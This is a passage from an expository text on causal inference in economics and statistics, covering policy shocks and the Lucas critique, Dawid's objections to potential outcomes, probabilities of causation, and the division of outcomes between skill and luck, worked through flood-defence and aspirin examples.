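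People who form expectations about a government are like Newcomb's predictor, but less accurate. Students who enrol because they expect higher fees are responding to the government's rule before it acts. A government may also do best to announce a plan, benefit from people's belief in it, and then abandon it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that this temptation is common in economic policy. The government is like someone who has convinced the predictor that she will take one box and could now gain another $100 by taking both. To evaluate the policy rather than the single act of breaking a promise, we have to ask whether the government would gain from being known to keep its promises.

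### What a policy shock is

Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, thought economists had drawn too sweeping a conclusion from Lucas's argument. Permanent changes of rule must be rare, since a rule that often changed would not be permanent. Most decisions take place within a pattern the public already knows. For example, if two parties disagree about how fast the money supply should grow, policy may swing between their views as their political strength changes. If this has gone on long enough, the records show how the economy responds to such swings, including the response due to changed expectations.

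Sims discusses an example by Kydland and Prescott in which unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected. With figures added, it could be:

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If people have always expected zero inflation, economists might infer from the records that 4% inflation would reduce unemployment from 5% to 3%. A government that acts on this succeeds at first, but once people expect 4% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% and the inflation remains. Sims accepts the example but says economists would soon notice their equation failing. They would find that unemployment depends on the gap between current inflation and its recent average, and would stop recommending more inflation, even if they had no theory of expectations.

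Sims calls Lucas's argument a "cautionary footnote" to the use of statistical models in choosing policies, rather than a deep objection to it. He sees it as a special case of the general warning against applying a model far outside the conditions that produced its data. An unfamiliar sequence of policy changes can be as risky as one unusually large change. If policy normally moves up and down at random by about 3% a quarter, three years of unbroken 3% rises are as unprecedented as one rise of 25%. This reply works well for a central bank's next decision but is less helpful to a country about to adopt a rule it has never tried. Sims agrees that economists need strong assumptions about private behaviour in that case.

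Even for ordinary decisions, the records are informative only if policy sometimes varied for reasons unrelated to the outcome's other causes. Economists call an unexpected departure from the prevailing rule a *policy shock*. Officials nearly always have reasons for what they do, but Sims argues that policy can still look partly random to the public because it depends on politics that outsiders can't fully predict. His simplest example is a tax on peanuts. If governments raised and lowered it according to their need for money, and that need had nothing to do with harvests or people's appetite for peanuts, a simple regression would show how the tax affects the price.

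*Practical Policy Evaluation* (Kocherlakota, 2018) states the conditions exactly. In its model, the government and the public both see the state of the economy, but the government also has private preferences, such as a stronger dislike of inflation or of sudden changes in interest rates. Given the public information, these preferences must be unrelated to the economy's other disturbances, and they must affect the economy only through the government's policy choice. They must also vary enough that the government sometimes makes each possible choice in each situation. The public can then attribute any decision to the government's preferences, so a surprising choice does not change its beliefs about the government's future behaviour.

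Under these conditions, and with enough data, a government can estimate the effect of each option from past periods when the economy looked the same. It does not need a theory of why the public responds as it does. A policy shock is a choice made for reasons independent of the outcome's other causes, given what the public knew. The policy-maker does not need to have been free in any deeper sense. For example, a rate rise may be a shock if the committee chose it because its new chair dislikes inflation, but not if the committee chose it because its private forecasts showed inflation coming, unless the economist can see the forecasts too. In macroeconomics, Kocherlakota considers this independence the more questionable part of his assumptions.

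Even a policy change that nobody expected can give a misleading estimate of the policy's effect. *Control VAR* (2025) distinguishes the later policy changes that a surprise causes from those it only predicts. Suppose an unexpected fee rise usually comes before another rise that ministers would have made anyway. A researcher who tracks enrolment after the first rise will then attribute the effects of both rises to the first.

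### From shocks to rules

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, prove that researchers can sometimes use shocks to work out what a different rule would do, a question Sims mostly set aside. Their idea is that people care about the path they expect interest rates to take, not whether a rule or a series of shocks produces it. If researchers know how the economy responds to a policy surprise today and to news about policy at every later date, they can combine these responses to imitate any rule the proof covers.

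In Grossman's example of engineers, an unexpected $1,000 rise in this year's fee reduces the number of graduates by 1,000. News that next year's fee will be $1,000 higher increases the number by 600, as students hurry to enrol. Together, the two changes reduce the number by 400, which is the effect of the permanent rule. Combining the surprise with news of a $500 rise next year reduces it by 700, which is the effect of the partly persistent change. To imitate the permanent rule in later years, a researcher would also need the effects of news about those years.

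An older method by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha uses only one kind of shock and imitates a new rule by surprising people again every period. In the example, students would face a higher fee each year while always expecting it to come down, and the method would predict 1,000 fewer graduates a year instead of 400. McKay and Wolf avoid these repeated surprises by placing all the shocks at the start, so that people expect the new path from the beginning.

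Their proof depends on three main assumptions:

- *Linearity.* Doubling a shock doubles its effect, and the effect is the same in booms and slumps.
- *Policy works only through its expected path.* This fails if the central bank knows something that the public does not, because a rate rise then also reveals information about the economy.
- *Each rule leads to a single equilibrium.* If a rule allows several, the method finds only one of them.

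None of these assumptions concerns free will, and evidence could count for or against each. For example, a researcher could compare large and small shocks, or check whether forecasters raise their inflation forecasts after a rate rise. Because of these assumptions, McKay and Wolf recommend the method for comparing ways of responding to booms and slumps, but not for changes that move the economy's long-run position, such as a new inflation target. A permanently higher fee is also a long-run change, and the method handles it here only because Grossman's equation is linear at every fee.

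In practice, researchers know the effects of only a few kinds of shock. McKay and Wolf used two published series of American monetary policy shocks, one in which interest rates move briefly and another in which they change more gradually. They asked how the economy would respond to a fall in the productivity of investment under five alternative policy rules, and chose the mixture of the two shocks that came closest to each rule. The approximation was good for four of the rules but poor for the one that held interest rates constant.

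*Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) later extends the equivalence between shocks and rules but describes it as "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique". It cites work by Martin Beraja showing that measured responses to shocks do not by themselves determine how people would adjust to a new rule. The missing information has to come from an assumption such as McKay and Wolf's second one.

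Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, ask how a central bank should choose when it has only estimates of these effects. Their example is the US Federal Reserve at the start of 2006, planning interest rates for the next eight quarters with the data available at the time. They compare two approaches, surprising people every quarter and announcing the plan in advance. For each, they work out the best interest-rate path if the estimates were exactly right, and the best path if the bank allows for uncertainty in the estimates.

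With quarterly surprises, both calculations gave much higher interest rates than the Federal Reserve set. But either plan would have required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and people would probably have come to expect them. With an announced plan, the calculation that allowed for uncertainty gave a moderate rise followed by cuts. The one that took the estimates as exact gave a path with a different shape and the opposite sign from the one it gave for quarterly surprises. In simulations, treating the estimates as exact instead of allowing for uncertainty typically made the bank's loss above the best achievable almost eight times as large with surprises and three times as large with announcements.

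## Whether unrealised outcomes must be assumed

The paired outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) belong to the *potential-outcome framework*, which the American statistician Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s. In the flood example, the framework assigns each town a definite outcome under "always spend" and another under "never spend", whatever the town goes on to do. Dawid writes in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) that the underlying idea is that both outcomes "are real and coexist". This is commitment (b), that the outcomes of the options not taken are definite facts.

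### Four kinds of town

If every town has both outcomes, there are four kinds of town. Spending saves some towns, which would otherwise flood. It harms others, which would have stayed dry without it, perhaps because a new wall traps rainwater. The remaining towns stay dry either way or flood either way. Since 82% of towns stay dry if they always spend and 34% if they never do:

saved + dry either way = 0.82

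harmed + dry either way = 0.34

Subtracting the second line from the first gives saved − harmed = 0.48, which is the average effect. But the two equations do not determine the four shares. The share that stays dry either way can't be more than 0.34, because no more towns than that stay dry without spending. It can't be less than 0.82 + 0.34 − 1 = 0.16, because the shares must add up to one. Everything in between is possible:

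| How the two outcomes pair up | Saved | Harmed | Dry either way | Flooded either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending harms nobody | 0.48 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| The outcomes are independent | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Spending harms as many as possible | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0 |

As in the drug trial described earlier, even a perfect experiment could not tell these cases apart. The share that spending saves could be anything from 0.48 to 0.66, and the share it harms could be anything from 0 to 0.18.

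Better records can narrow these ranges. Suppose that half the towns stand on high ground, where all stay dry if they always spend and 60% stay dry if they never spend. On low ground, the figures are 64% and 8%. The overall averages are still 0.82 and 0.34. On high ground, spending harms no towns and saves exactly 40% of them. On low ground, it saves between 56% and 64%. The share saved overall must now be between 0.48 and 0.52, and the share harmed between 0 and 0.04. Each range would shrink to a single value only if, in every group of towns, the outcome under at least one of the two policies were certain.

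### Dawid's objection

Dawid objected in 2000 to basing causal inference on pairs of outcomes that nobody can observe together. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, distinguishes this from ordinary limits on measurement, which a better instrument might remove. Timing the same headache with and without aspirin is logically impossible, so Dawid calls claims about the difference between the two times "fundamentally metaphysical". Two models can match on everything observable and still imply different things about that difference, as the three rows of the table do.

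This problem does not affect the average effect, which is the same however the outcomes pair up, but it does affect some other summaries. Dawid (2020) gives the example of a ratio in *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is*. Suppose that two headaches would last 20 and 80 minutes without aspirin, and 10 and 40 minutes with it. The average saving is 25 minutes under either pairing, but the average ratio of the time with aspirin to the time without it changes. If 10 goes with 20 and 40 with 80, aspirin halves both headaches and the average ratio is 0.5. If 10 goes with 80 and 40 with 20, the average ratio is 1.06, which makes aspirin look slightly harmful.

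Dawid also thinks the pairs have misled statisticians in practice. In 1935, Jerzy Neyman took "the treatment has no effect" to mean that the individual effects average zero across the units in the experiment. He found that, under this definition, the usual test was biased for some standard designs, such as the Latin square, in which each treatment appears once in every row and column of a grid of plots. Removing the bias requires assuming that the treatment has the same effect on every plot, which nobody can check. Dawid would instead ask whether the yields under the different treatments follow the same distribution.

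In his reply to Dawid, *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, Pearl (2000) points out that ordinary scientific laws also make counterfactual claims. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a different current. Engineers can test the law even though nobody can pass two currents through the resistor at once. Pearl also argues that Dawid's warning about untestable assumptions is either empty or self-contradictory, because an assumption that makes no practical difference is harmless, and people can test one that does by acting on it.

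The comparison with Ohm's law works well for things that stay the same from one measurement to the next. Pearl's other argument overlooks cases where people care about harm itself. Suppose a government considers harming one town as bad as saving four is good. If spending saves 48% of towns and harms none, the government should spend, because the balance is +0.48. If spending saves 66% and harms 18%, it should not, because the balance is 0.66 − 4 × 0.18 = −0.06. If it does spend, 82% of towns will stay dry in both cases, so it will never learn whether the spending harmed any.

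The dispute has continued in medicine, where Pearl and others have proposed a new way of choosing treatments for individual patients. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided" and defend traditional decision theory.

### Regimes instead of pairs

*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) sets out Dawid's own approach in detail. The approach has five main steps and starts with a person who has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin.

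1. *Label the regimes.* A *regime indicator*, F, records how the treatment came about. F = 1 means that someone imposed aspirin, F = 0 that someone withheld it, and F = ∅ that people did whatever they would naturally do. F has no probability of its own. It only labels the circumstances.
2. *Use one outcome.* Y is the length of the headache. It has one distribution when F = 1 and another when F = 0, and nothing pairs a value from one with a value from the other.
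3. *Find similar cases.* The person looks for people whose headaches are *exchangeable* with her own, which means that she would make the same forecast for all of them if they had the same treatment.
4. *Connect the regimes.* If the only data come from people who chose for themselves, she needs the outcome, given the treatment, not to depend on the regime. With T = 1 for people who took aspirin, the condition is P(Y | T = 1, F = ∅) = P(Y | F = 1), and likewise for people who didn't take it.
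5. *Compare.* She chooses whichever distribution she prefers. If she cares only about the average length, she needs only the average effect, E(Y | F = 1) − E(Y | F = 0).

Suppose that half of all headaches are mild and half are severe. Left to themselves, people take aspirin for 80% of severe headaches and 20% of mild ones. The average lengths, in minutes, are:

| | Aspirin imposed | Aspirin withheld | Chose aspirin | Chose no aspirin |
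|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Severe | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| All | 30 | 50 | 36 | 38 |

The average effect is 30 − 50 = −20 minutes, but comparing people who chose for themselves gives −2. The condition in the fourth step fails when all headaches are taken together, since headaches averaged 36 minutes among people who chose aspirin and 30 among people who had to take it. The condition holds among mild headaches and among severe ones, so a researcher who records severity can recover the correct answer. Dawid emphasises that such conditions can be tested, at least in principle, by comparing how often each outcome occurs in each regime.

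Dawid calls the distributions for F = 1 and F = 0 *hypothetical*. "If I take aspirin, my headache will probably last half an hour" is a hypothetical claim about a decision still to come. "If I had not taken aspirin, my headache would have lasted longer" is a counterfactual claim about a headache that is over. Dawid complains that statisticians often call both counterfactual, although the hypothetical claim contradicts no known fact. The average effect needs only hypothetical claims, because it is a difference between two averages and need not be an average of individual differences. On this view, nothing is missing from the data, so Dawid questions whether causal inference has the "fundamental problem" that Holland described.

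His method can even answer a question that seems to be about unrealised outcomes, namely how much aspirin helps the people who choose to take it. When people choose for themselves, the average headache lasts 37 minutes, compared with 50 when nobody may have aspirin. Only half of them take it, so the whole 13-minute reduction must come from that half:

effect on those who choose aspirin = (37 − 50) / 0.5 = −26 minutes

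This calculation assumes that a rule against aspirin makes no difference to people who would not have taken it without the rule. It doesn't use severity or what would have happened to any particular person.

Dawid must still rely on some judgements that data cannot settle. In his 2004 paper, he accepts that exchangeability is "physically untestable". A person might compare her headache with other people's or with her own earlier ones, and the two comparisons could give different forecasts. Dawid concludes that there is no objective distribution to discover. Anyone who forecasts from past cases, such as a meteorologist forecasting rain, makes this kind of judgement, so it is not an assumption about agency.

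### The free choice that remains

Dawid appears to keep commitment (a), that the chooser is free. He describes an agent who "has free choice among a set of available actions" and says that his approach is close to the agency theories of causation. He treats external manipulation as an "undefined primitive", an idea that people understand well enough even though philosophers disagree about it. Yet in 2004 he wrote that his approach lets scientists discuss causes without worrying about free will or determinism.

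These statements are compatible if only the interpretation of the formal conditions needs the primitive, and the conditions themselves do not. The condition in the fourth step compares the lengths of two groups of headaches. If a machine handed out the aspirin according to the digits of π, the condition would have the same content and a researcher could test it in the same way. Dawid says his approach is not restricted to interventions. One of his examples is a theory that inflation depends on interest rates, supply and demand in the same way across different countries and periods. The regimes in this example are economies, and nobody needs to have imposed anything on them.

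Free choice helps explain why F has no probability, since a person making a decision doesn't usually forecast it. She can also use the idea of manipulation to identify which variable is the cause and which past cases belong under F = 1. But a researcher can sort these cases without knowing whether anyone was free, by describing a procedure such as "a nurse gives aspirin to every second patient on the list". The researcher needs to know whether the procedure affects headaches other than through the aspirin, which is an empirical question. The person with the headache has to see herself as choosing in order to use the result, but the researcher can calculate it without this assumption.

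### How different the two frameworks are

Richardson and Robins, who work with potential outcomes, think their approach is closer to Dawid's than he suggests. Both relate what happens when people are left alone to what would happen under an intervention. Dawid does this with equations that link separate distributions. The usual potential-outcome model instead gives each person an outcome for every possible intervention and puts these outcomes into one joint distribution.

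They also note that Dawid's newer theory assumes more about what exists than his earlier one, because it adds a variable for the treatment a person was going to receive before anyone intervened. The calculation for people who choose aspirin needs this variable to identify the same group when aspirin is unavailable. In many cases, such an intention is an ordinary fact. A researcher could ask people whether they plan to take aspirin and then decide whether to allow it, although the question might influence some of them.

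Richardson and Robins then show that their own framework can manage with less. They replace the usual consistency condition, which links each person's potential and realised outcomes, with a weaker one, *distributional consistency*. Applied to aspirin, it means that the following two probabilities are equal for every length of headache, y:

- the probability that someone left alone takes aspirin and has a headache of length y
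- the probability that someone intends to take aspirin and has a headache of length y, when a researcher imposes aspirin on everyone

This condition does not involve the same person's outcomes both with and without aspirin. Richardson and Robins represent their assumptions with *single-world intervention graphs*, each describing one intervention at a time, and prove their results without requiring any link between the outcomes in different graphs. They find this version essentially equivalent to Dawid's.

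An economist can therefore write Y(1) and Y(0) when estimating an average effect without accepting commitment (b). She needs more only when her question or assumptions combine the two outcomes for the same unit, for example when she asks how many towns the spending harmed.

### Probabilities for what did not happen

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) looks for a compromise between Pearl and Dawid on questions like this one. Pearl assumes that adding enough variables can turn any model that involves chance into a deterministic one, so every counterfactual question has a true answer even if nobody knows it. Beckers agrees with Dawid that the extra variables may not correspond to anything real.

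A simplified version of Beckers's argument uses a machine with three basic states, red, green and blue, and a screen that shows the current state. If a model describes the machine only as "red" or "not red", it cannot predict whether the screen will show green or blue when the machine is not red. A second variable could distinguish green from blue, but Beckers requires that the variables in a causal model can occur in every combination. The second variable would then have to take different values when the machine is red too, which would divide a basic state. He accepts that a modeller could avoid the difficulty by choosing better variables, but he thinks nobody has a satisfactory rule for choosing them.

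His alternative applies to models that include every relevant cause and may still leave something to chance. Once an outcome has happened, it is certain. The outcome of an option not taken simply keeps the probability it had beforehand, so the two potential outcomes are independent. For the flood defences, this gives the middle row of the earlier table:

saved = 0.82 × (1 − 0.34) = 0.54

harmed = (1 − 0.82) × 0.34 = 0.06

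Beckers regards unrealised outcomes as artefacts of the notation rather than facts, and treats the independence assumption as a formal way of making them irrelevant. He points out that Dawid briefly suggested the same assumption in 2000.

Beckers also cites an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil about Russian roulette with a choice of two guns, one with six chambers and one with seven, each holding one bullet. Choosing the seven-chamber gun lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7, a reduction of 1/42. If the spins are independent, this choice saves the player in 6 cases out of 42 and kills the player in 5 others where the player would have survived with the six-chamber gun.

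Independence is plausible for the guns because the two spins are unrelated. It is less plausible for towns, because the same high ground protects a town under both policies. If outcomes are independent within each group, the earlier figures for high and low ground imply that spending saves 49% of towns and harms 1%. An economist who didn't know about the high ground would calculate 54% and 6% from the same records. Beckers accepts that his method is useful only where people can establish that a model is complete, and suggests computer programs and manufacturing processes as examples.

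Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, leave the connection between the two outcomes open. They assign a probability to every combination of events in an actual world and a counterfactual one. In one of their examples, a patient has a 90% chance of surviving a disease. The probability of surviving in both worlds is 0.89, the probability of dying in both is 0.09, and each mixed result has a probability of 0.01. A patient who survived in the actual world would then have a 99% chance of surviving in the counterfactual one, compared with 90% if the worlds were independent. Each row of the flood table also describes a possible space of this kind. The mathematics makes a researcher's assumption about the pairing explicit but provides no evidence about which pairing is right.

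Park and colleagues also separate counterfactuals from interventions. In one of their examples, a student skipped a revision class and failed the exam. They ask how likely the student would have been to pass in a world where the student was seen to attend, and with their illustrative probabilities the answer is 20%. This is different from asking what would have happened if somebody had forced the student to attend, and it does not require anyone to have changed anything. Their method uses counterfactuals without interventions, the reverse of Dawid's. Believing that unrealised outcomes are facts therefore does not commit someone to any view about whether agents can intervene.

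## Dividing one realised outcome between choice and chance

Someone with a headache can use Dawid's method to decide whether to take aspirin without making any claim about unrealised outcomes, but she cannot use it to work out afterwards whether the aspirin cured her. A town that spent money on flood defences in both years and then stayed dry has the same problem. Its council knows that always spending raises a town's chance of staying dry from 0.34 to 0.82. The mayor wants to know whether the spending kept this town dry, and how much credit the council deserves rather than the weather.

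### What a policy does and what it did

In 2014, more than three thousand women in the United States sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) explains that the women had to prove both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court ruled for Pfizer. It found that the women had not shown that Lipitor can cause diabetes at the three lower doses, though it was willing to consider the claim for the highest. In the two cases chosen for closer study, it found that the women had not shown that Lipitor caused their diabetes either.

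Data on other patients can help a woman decide whether to take Lipitor. Once she has taken the drug and developed diabetes, there is nothing left to predict, but she still doesn't know whether the drug caused the diabetes. Dawid and Musio conclude that she can make the decision without counterfactuals, but that nobody can analyse the claim about her own case without them. This is a notable concession, because Dawid had argued against counterfactuals in statistics for two decades. Commitment (b), that the outcomes of the options not taken are definite facts, is therefore much harder to avoid when the question is about a single past case.

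### The probability that the spending was necessary

The usual way to make the mayor's first question precise is to ask for the *probability of necessity*, the probability that a town that spent and stayed dry would have flooded if it had not spent:

PN = P(flooded under "never spend" | spent and stayed dry)

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how much data can reveal about this number. Write p₁ for the chance of staying dry under "always spend" and p₀ for the chance under "never spend", both taken from an experiment. If the town's decision to spend was unrelated to its other prospects, then:

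max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

With p₁ = 0.82 and p₀ = 0.34, the lower limit is 0.48 / 0.82 = 0.59 and the upper limit is 0.66 / 0.82 = 0.80. These limits follow from the earlier table of four kinds of town. Of every 100 towns that always spend, 82 stay dry, and between 48 and 66 of those 82 would have flooded without the spending.

If spending never causes a flood, the probability is exactly 0.59. Data can provide evidence against this assumption but can't prove it. If it is true, the share of towns that stay dry in ordinary practice must lie between the shares under "never spend" and "always spend". The recorded share of 0.61 is in this range, but it could also be there if spending caused floods in a few towns.

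Courts have often asked whether an exposure at least doubles the risk of an injury, because the lower limit on the probability of necessity then reaches 0.5 and causation becomes more likely than not. Always spending makes a town 2.4 times as likely to stay dry, so the mayor's spending would pass this test. But *The Probability of Causation* notes that the probability of necessity may still be above 0.5 when the ratio is below 2.

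More information about the town can also change the verdict. With the earlier figures for high and low ground, the probability that the spending was necessary is exactly 0.40 for a dry town on high ground and between 0.88 and 1 for one on low ground. A court that did not know where the town stood would say that the spending probably kept it dry, but if the court learned that the town was on high ground, it would say that the spending probably did not.

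Real studies rarely give such sharp results. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) cites a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which Manabu Kuroki and Zhihong Cai estimated the share of patients for whom an outcome would occur with an exposure but not without it. Dividing the patients into groups lowered the upper limit on this share from 0.237 to 0.168 but left the lower limit at zero. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens such limits using what researchers know about the causal structure, even if their diagram of it is incomplete.

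Data on how people choose can sometimes help determine whether a treatment caused an individual's outcome. In an example from *The Probability of Causation*, 30% of people in a trial recover from a headache with aspirin and 12% recover without it. From the trial alone, the probability that aspirin cured someone who took it and recovered is between 0.6 and 1. Suppose that when people choose for themselves, 12% of them skip the aspirin and recover. Since the trial shows that only 12% of people would recover without aspirin, none of those who chose aspirin would have recovered without it, and the probability is 1. This inference relies on confounding, which would bias a simple comparison of the two groups.

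The probability of necessity is not a share of the credit. If a man who smoked and lived beside a busy road for 20 years develops lung cancer, he may have needed both the smoke and the traffic fumes to fall ill. The probabilities that smoking was necessary and that pollution was necessary can then add up to more than 1. To divide a dry year between the council and the weather, the mayor needs quantities that add up to the outcome.

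### Skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, provide quantities for dividing an outcome between choice and chance. They work in reinforcement learning, where a program has to learn which of its actions led to a reward. In their opening example, two people buy lottery tickets and one wins a million dollars. The winner's choice of numbers led to the prize, but both choices had the same expected value, so the difference between their outcomes is luck.

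The method extends this idea to a series of choices. Count the outcome as 1 if the town stays dry and 0 if it floods, and pick a reference policy. The method uses four quantities:

- *The value of a situation, V.* This is the chance of staying dry if the town follows the reference policy from now on.
- *The value of an act, Q.* This is the chance of staying dry if the town takes that act now and follows the reference policy afterwards.
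- *The agent's advantage, A = Q − V.* This is the advantage defined earlier, measured against the reference policy.
- *Nature's advantage, B = (V of the next situation) − Q.* This is how much better or worse things turn out than the town could have expected after its act. At the end, the outcome itself takes the place of the next V.

For two years, start with the town's initial prospects, V₀, and add each change in turn:

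outcome = V₀ + (Q₁ − V₀) + (V₁ − Q₁) + (Q₂ − V₁) + (outcome − Q₂)

Every term on the right cancels except the outcome, so the equation is true for any history and any reference policy. The first and third brackets are the agent's advantages, and the second and fourth are nature's. For any number of steps:

outcome = V₀ + sum of the agent's advantages ("skill") + sum of nature's advantages ("luck")

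Pan and Schölkopf's full version also allows for rewards along the way and for giving later ones less weight. They began with environments that involve no chance, where the agent's advantages alone explain the difference between a result and V₀. When chance is involved, these advantages leave part of the difference unexplained. Pan and Schölkopf interpret the unexplained part by imagining a second agent, "nature", that picks each new situation with fixed odds, and they show that this part is the sum of nature's advantages.

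### One history, three answers

Suppose the town spent in year one but still ended up with bad defences, then spent again in year two and did not flood. Under the reference policy, the town tosses a coin each year to decide whether to spend.

1. *Year-two prospects.* With good defences, the town's chance of staying dry is the average of 0.9 and 0.7, which is 0.80. With bad defences, it is the average of 0.5 and 0.1, which is 0.30.
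2. *Starting value.* Spending in year one leads to good defences 80% of the time, so its value is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70. The value of holding back is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.50. The coin picks each half of the time, so the town starts at 0.60.
3. *Spending in year one.* This raises the town's prospects from 0.60 to 0.70, an advantage of 0.10.
4. *Bad defences.* Its prospects fall from 0.70 to 0.30, which is bad luck of −0.40.
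5. *Spending in year two.* With bad defences, spending gives a chance of 0.50 instead of 0.30, an advantage of 0.20.
6. *No flood.* The outcome is 1 where the town could expect 0.50, which is good luck of 0.50.

Skill is therefore 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, and luck is −0.40 + 0.50 = 0.10. Together with the starting value of 0.60, they add up to 1.

If the reference is "never spend", the town's year-two prospects are 0.7 with good defences and 0.1 with bad ones. It starts at 0.34, and spending in year one raises this to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the reference is "always spend", the year-two prospects are 0.9 and 0.5, and the town starts at 0.82. Since it did just what this reference policy prescribes, neither of its acts has any advantage. The full results are:

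| | Toss a coin | Never spend | Always spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Spending in year one | +0.10 | +0.24 | 0 |
| Bad defences | −0.40 | −0.48 | −0.32 |
| Spending in year two | +0.20 | +0.40 | 0 |
| No flood | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| **Skill** | **0.30** | **0.64** | **0** |
| **Luck** | **0.10** | **0.02** | **0.18** |

The mayor could say that the council's decisions account for 0.64 of the result and luck for almost none. An opponent could reply that any competent council would have spent the money, so this one deserves no credit for doing what people should expect. Like the treasurer and the campaigner earlier, they disagree only about the reference policy.

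Averaged over many towns, this measure of skill equals the ordinary causal effect. Against "never spend", spending in year one is worth 0.24. Spending in year two is worth 0.2 to the 80% of towns that then have good defences and 0.4 to the other 20%. The average skill of towns that always spend is therefore:

0.24 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48

This is the effect of "always spend" found earlier, and luck averages zero. A single town's figure is less stable because it depends on how its defences turn out. If this town's defences had turned out good, the figure for the same two decisions would have been 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.44 instead of 0.64, because there would have been less damage for the second round of spending to make up for.

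A skill of 0.64 is not the probability that the spending made the difference. In year two, the town had bad defences. Of every 100 such towns, 50 stay dry if they spend and 10 if they hold back. At most 10 of the 50 would have stayed dry anyway, so spending saved at least 40 of them, and the probability that it was necessary is between 0.8 and 1. The advantage of spending over holding back is 0.40. Like any average effect, this advantage requires no assumption about what would have happened to this town, so the mayor cannot learn from it whether the town would have flooded without the spending.

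Luck here is whatever part of the outcome the recorded situation and act do not predict, so the split does not require the future to be open, either. In an environment without chance, all the luck terms are zero. The flood appears as luck in the table only because the description of the town leaves out the weather. If the records described the coming rainfall in enough detail to predict the result, the luck would move into the starting value or into skill.

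### Luck in games

Some researchers measure luck across many plays of a game instead of within one. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, had a practical reason for doing so, since the legality of online poker in the United States depends partly on whether chance or skill predominates. They treat the deck as a "chance player" and split the variance of the result, Y:

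Var(Y) = Var[E(Y | chance)] + E[Var(Y | chance)]

If each shuffled deck were played many times, the average result would differ from deck to deck. The variance of these averages is the part of the variance in winnings due to chance. Cloud and Laber applied this method to about 150,000 hands against DeepStack, a poker program. For most players, chance explained between 0% and 2% of the variance in winnings.

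The formula measures how far the deck alone favours one side, so this result does not mean that poker is 98% skill. Cloud and Laber illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. If both players pick at random, each is equally likely to win, draw or lose, and most people would call the result luck. But the game has no dice or cards and therefore no chance player, so the formula puts the part due to chance at zero. That part stays at zero even if a machine that picks at random replaces one of the players, because each of the machine's moves has an average result of zero against an opponent who also picks at random, and so the averages do not vary. The formula does not count luck that comes from the combination of two moves.

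Pan and Schölkopf's method handles the game against the machine better. Every move has the same expected result, so the player has no advantage and the method attributes the whole result to luck. If the opponent is a person, that person's choices also count as luck, because the method treats everything outside the agent as nature. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates other agents' choices from the environment by dividing the effect of one agent's act into a part that works through their later decisions and a part that works through the environment. For example, a doctor's choice of treatment might affect a patient partly by changing what an AI system recommends next.

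Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, also reject the idea that luck is whatever is outside the players' control, because it would class rock-paper-scissors, like chess, as a game without luck. They mention a game in which one player names a position in the digits of π and the other has ten seconds to name the digit there. The second player can only guess, even though nothing in the game is random.

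Gilbert and Wells instead measure skill by how much knowing who is playing helps to predict the result, and count the rest as luck. Suppose that half of a game's players are strong and half are weak, that strong players beat weak ones 90% of the time, and that players of equal strength each win half of their games. Against a random opponent, strong players win 70% of the time and weak ones 30%. By Gilbert and Wells's formula, the game is then 88% luck. If the weak players quit, it becomes 100% luck, although the rules and the remaining players haven't changed. Gilbert and Wells accept that any such measure depends on the population. A country whose politicians all had the same excellent training might therefore appear to owe its growth entirely to luck.

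### Sharing credit among several acts

Compared with "never spend", the second year's spending has an effect of 0.24 or 0.32, depending on which year one counts first. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a joint gain among the members of a group by averaging each member's contribution over every order in which the members could join. This method assigns 0.28 to the second year's spending and 0.20 to the first year's, which add up to the total effect of 0.48.

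*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies this idea to single histories. Its program replays what happened but replaces some of the acts with those of a reference policy. The program reuses the real result wherever the replay matches the real history, and otherwise draws a new one.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated task of 100 steps in which the first act leads to one of two branches. On the "skill" branch, the last act decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the "luck" branch, a coin toss decides, and nothing the program does later affects the reward. They argue that the last act should get no credit on the luck branch, and that the first act should get more credit when it leads to a success on the skill branch. Of the methods they compared, only theirs met both requirements. The ordinary advantage met the first but not the second.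 If the reference policy acts at random, both branches have an expected reward of one half, so the first act has zero advantage whichever branch it leads to.

The better credit also helped programs learn, but only under some conditions. When Li and colleagues added a lot of random noise to the rewards, their method outperformed all the others. Without the noise, several other methods matched or beat it.

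The mayor would probably be surprised by the method's verdict on the town. Suppose that the town's own policy is always to spend and that the reference is "never spend". The replays give these chances of staying dry:

| Acts replaced | Chance of staying dry |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Year two only | 0.10 |
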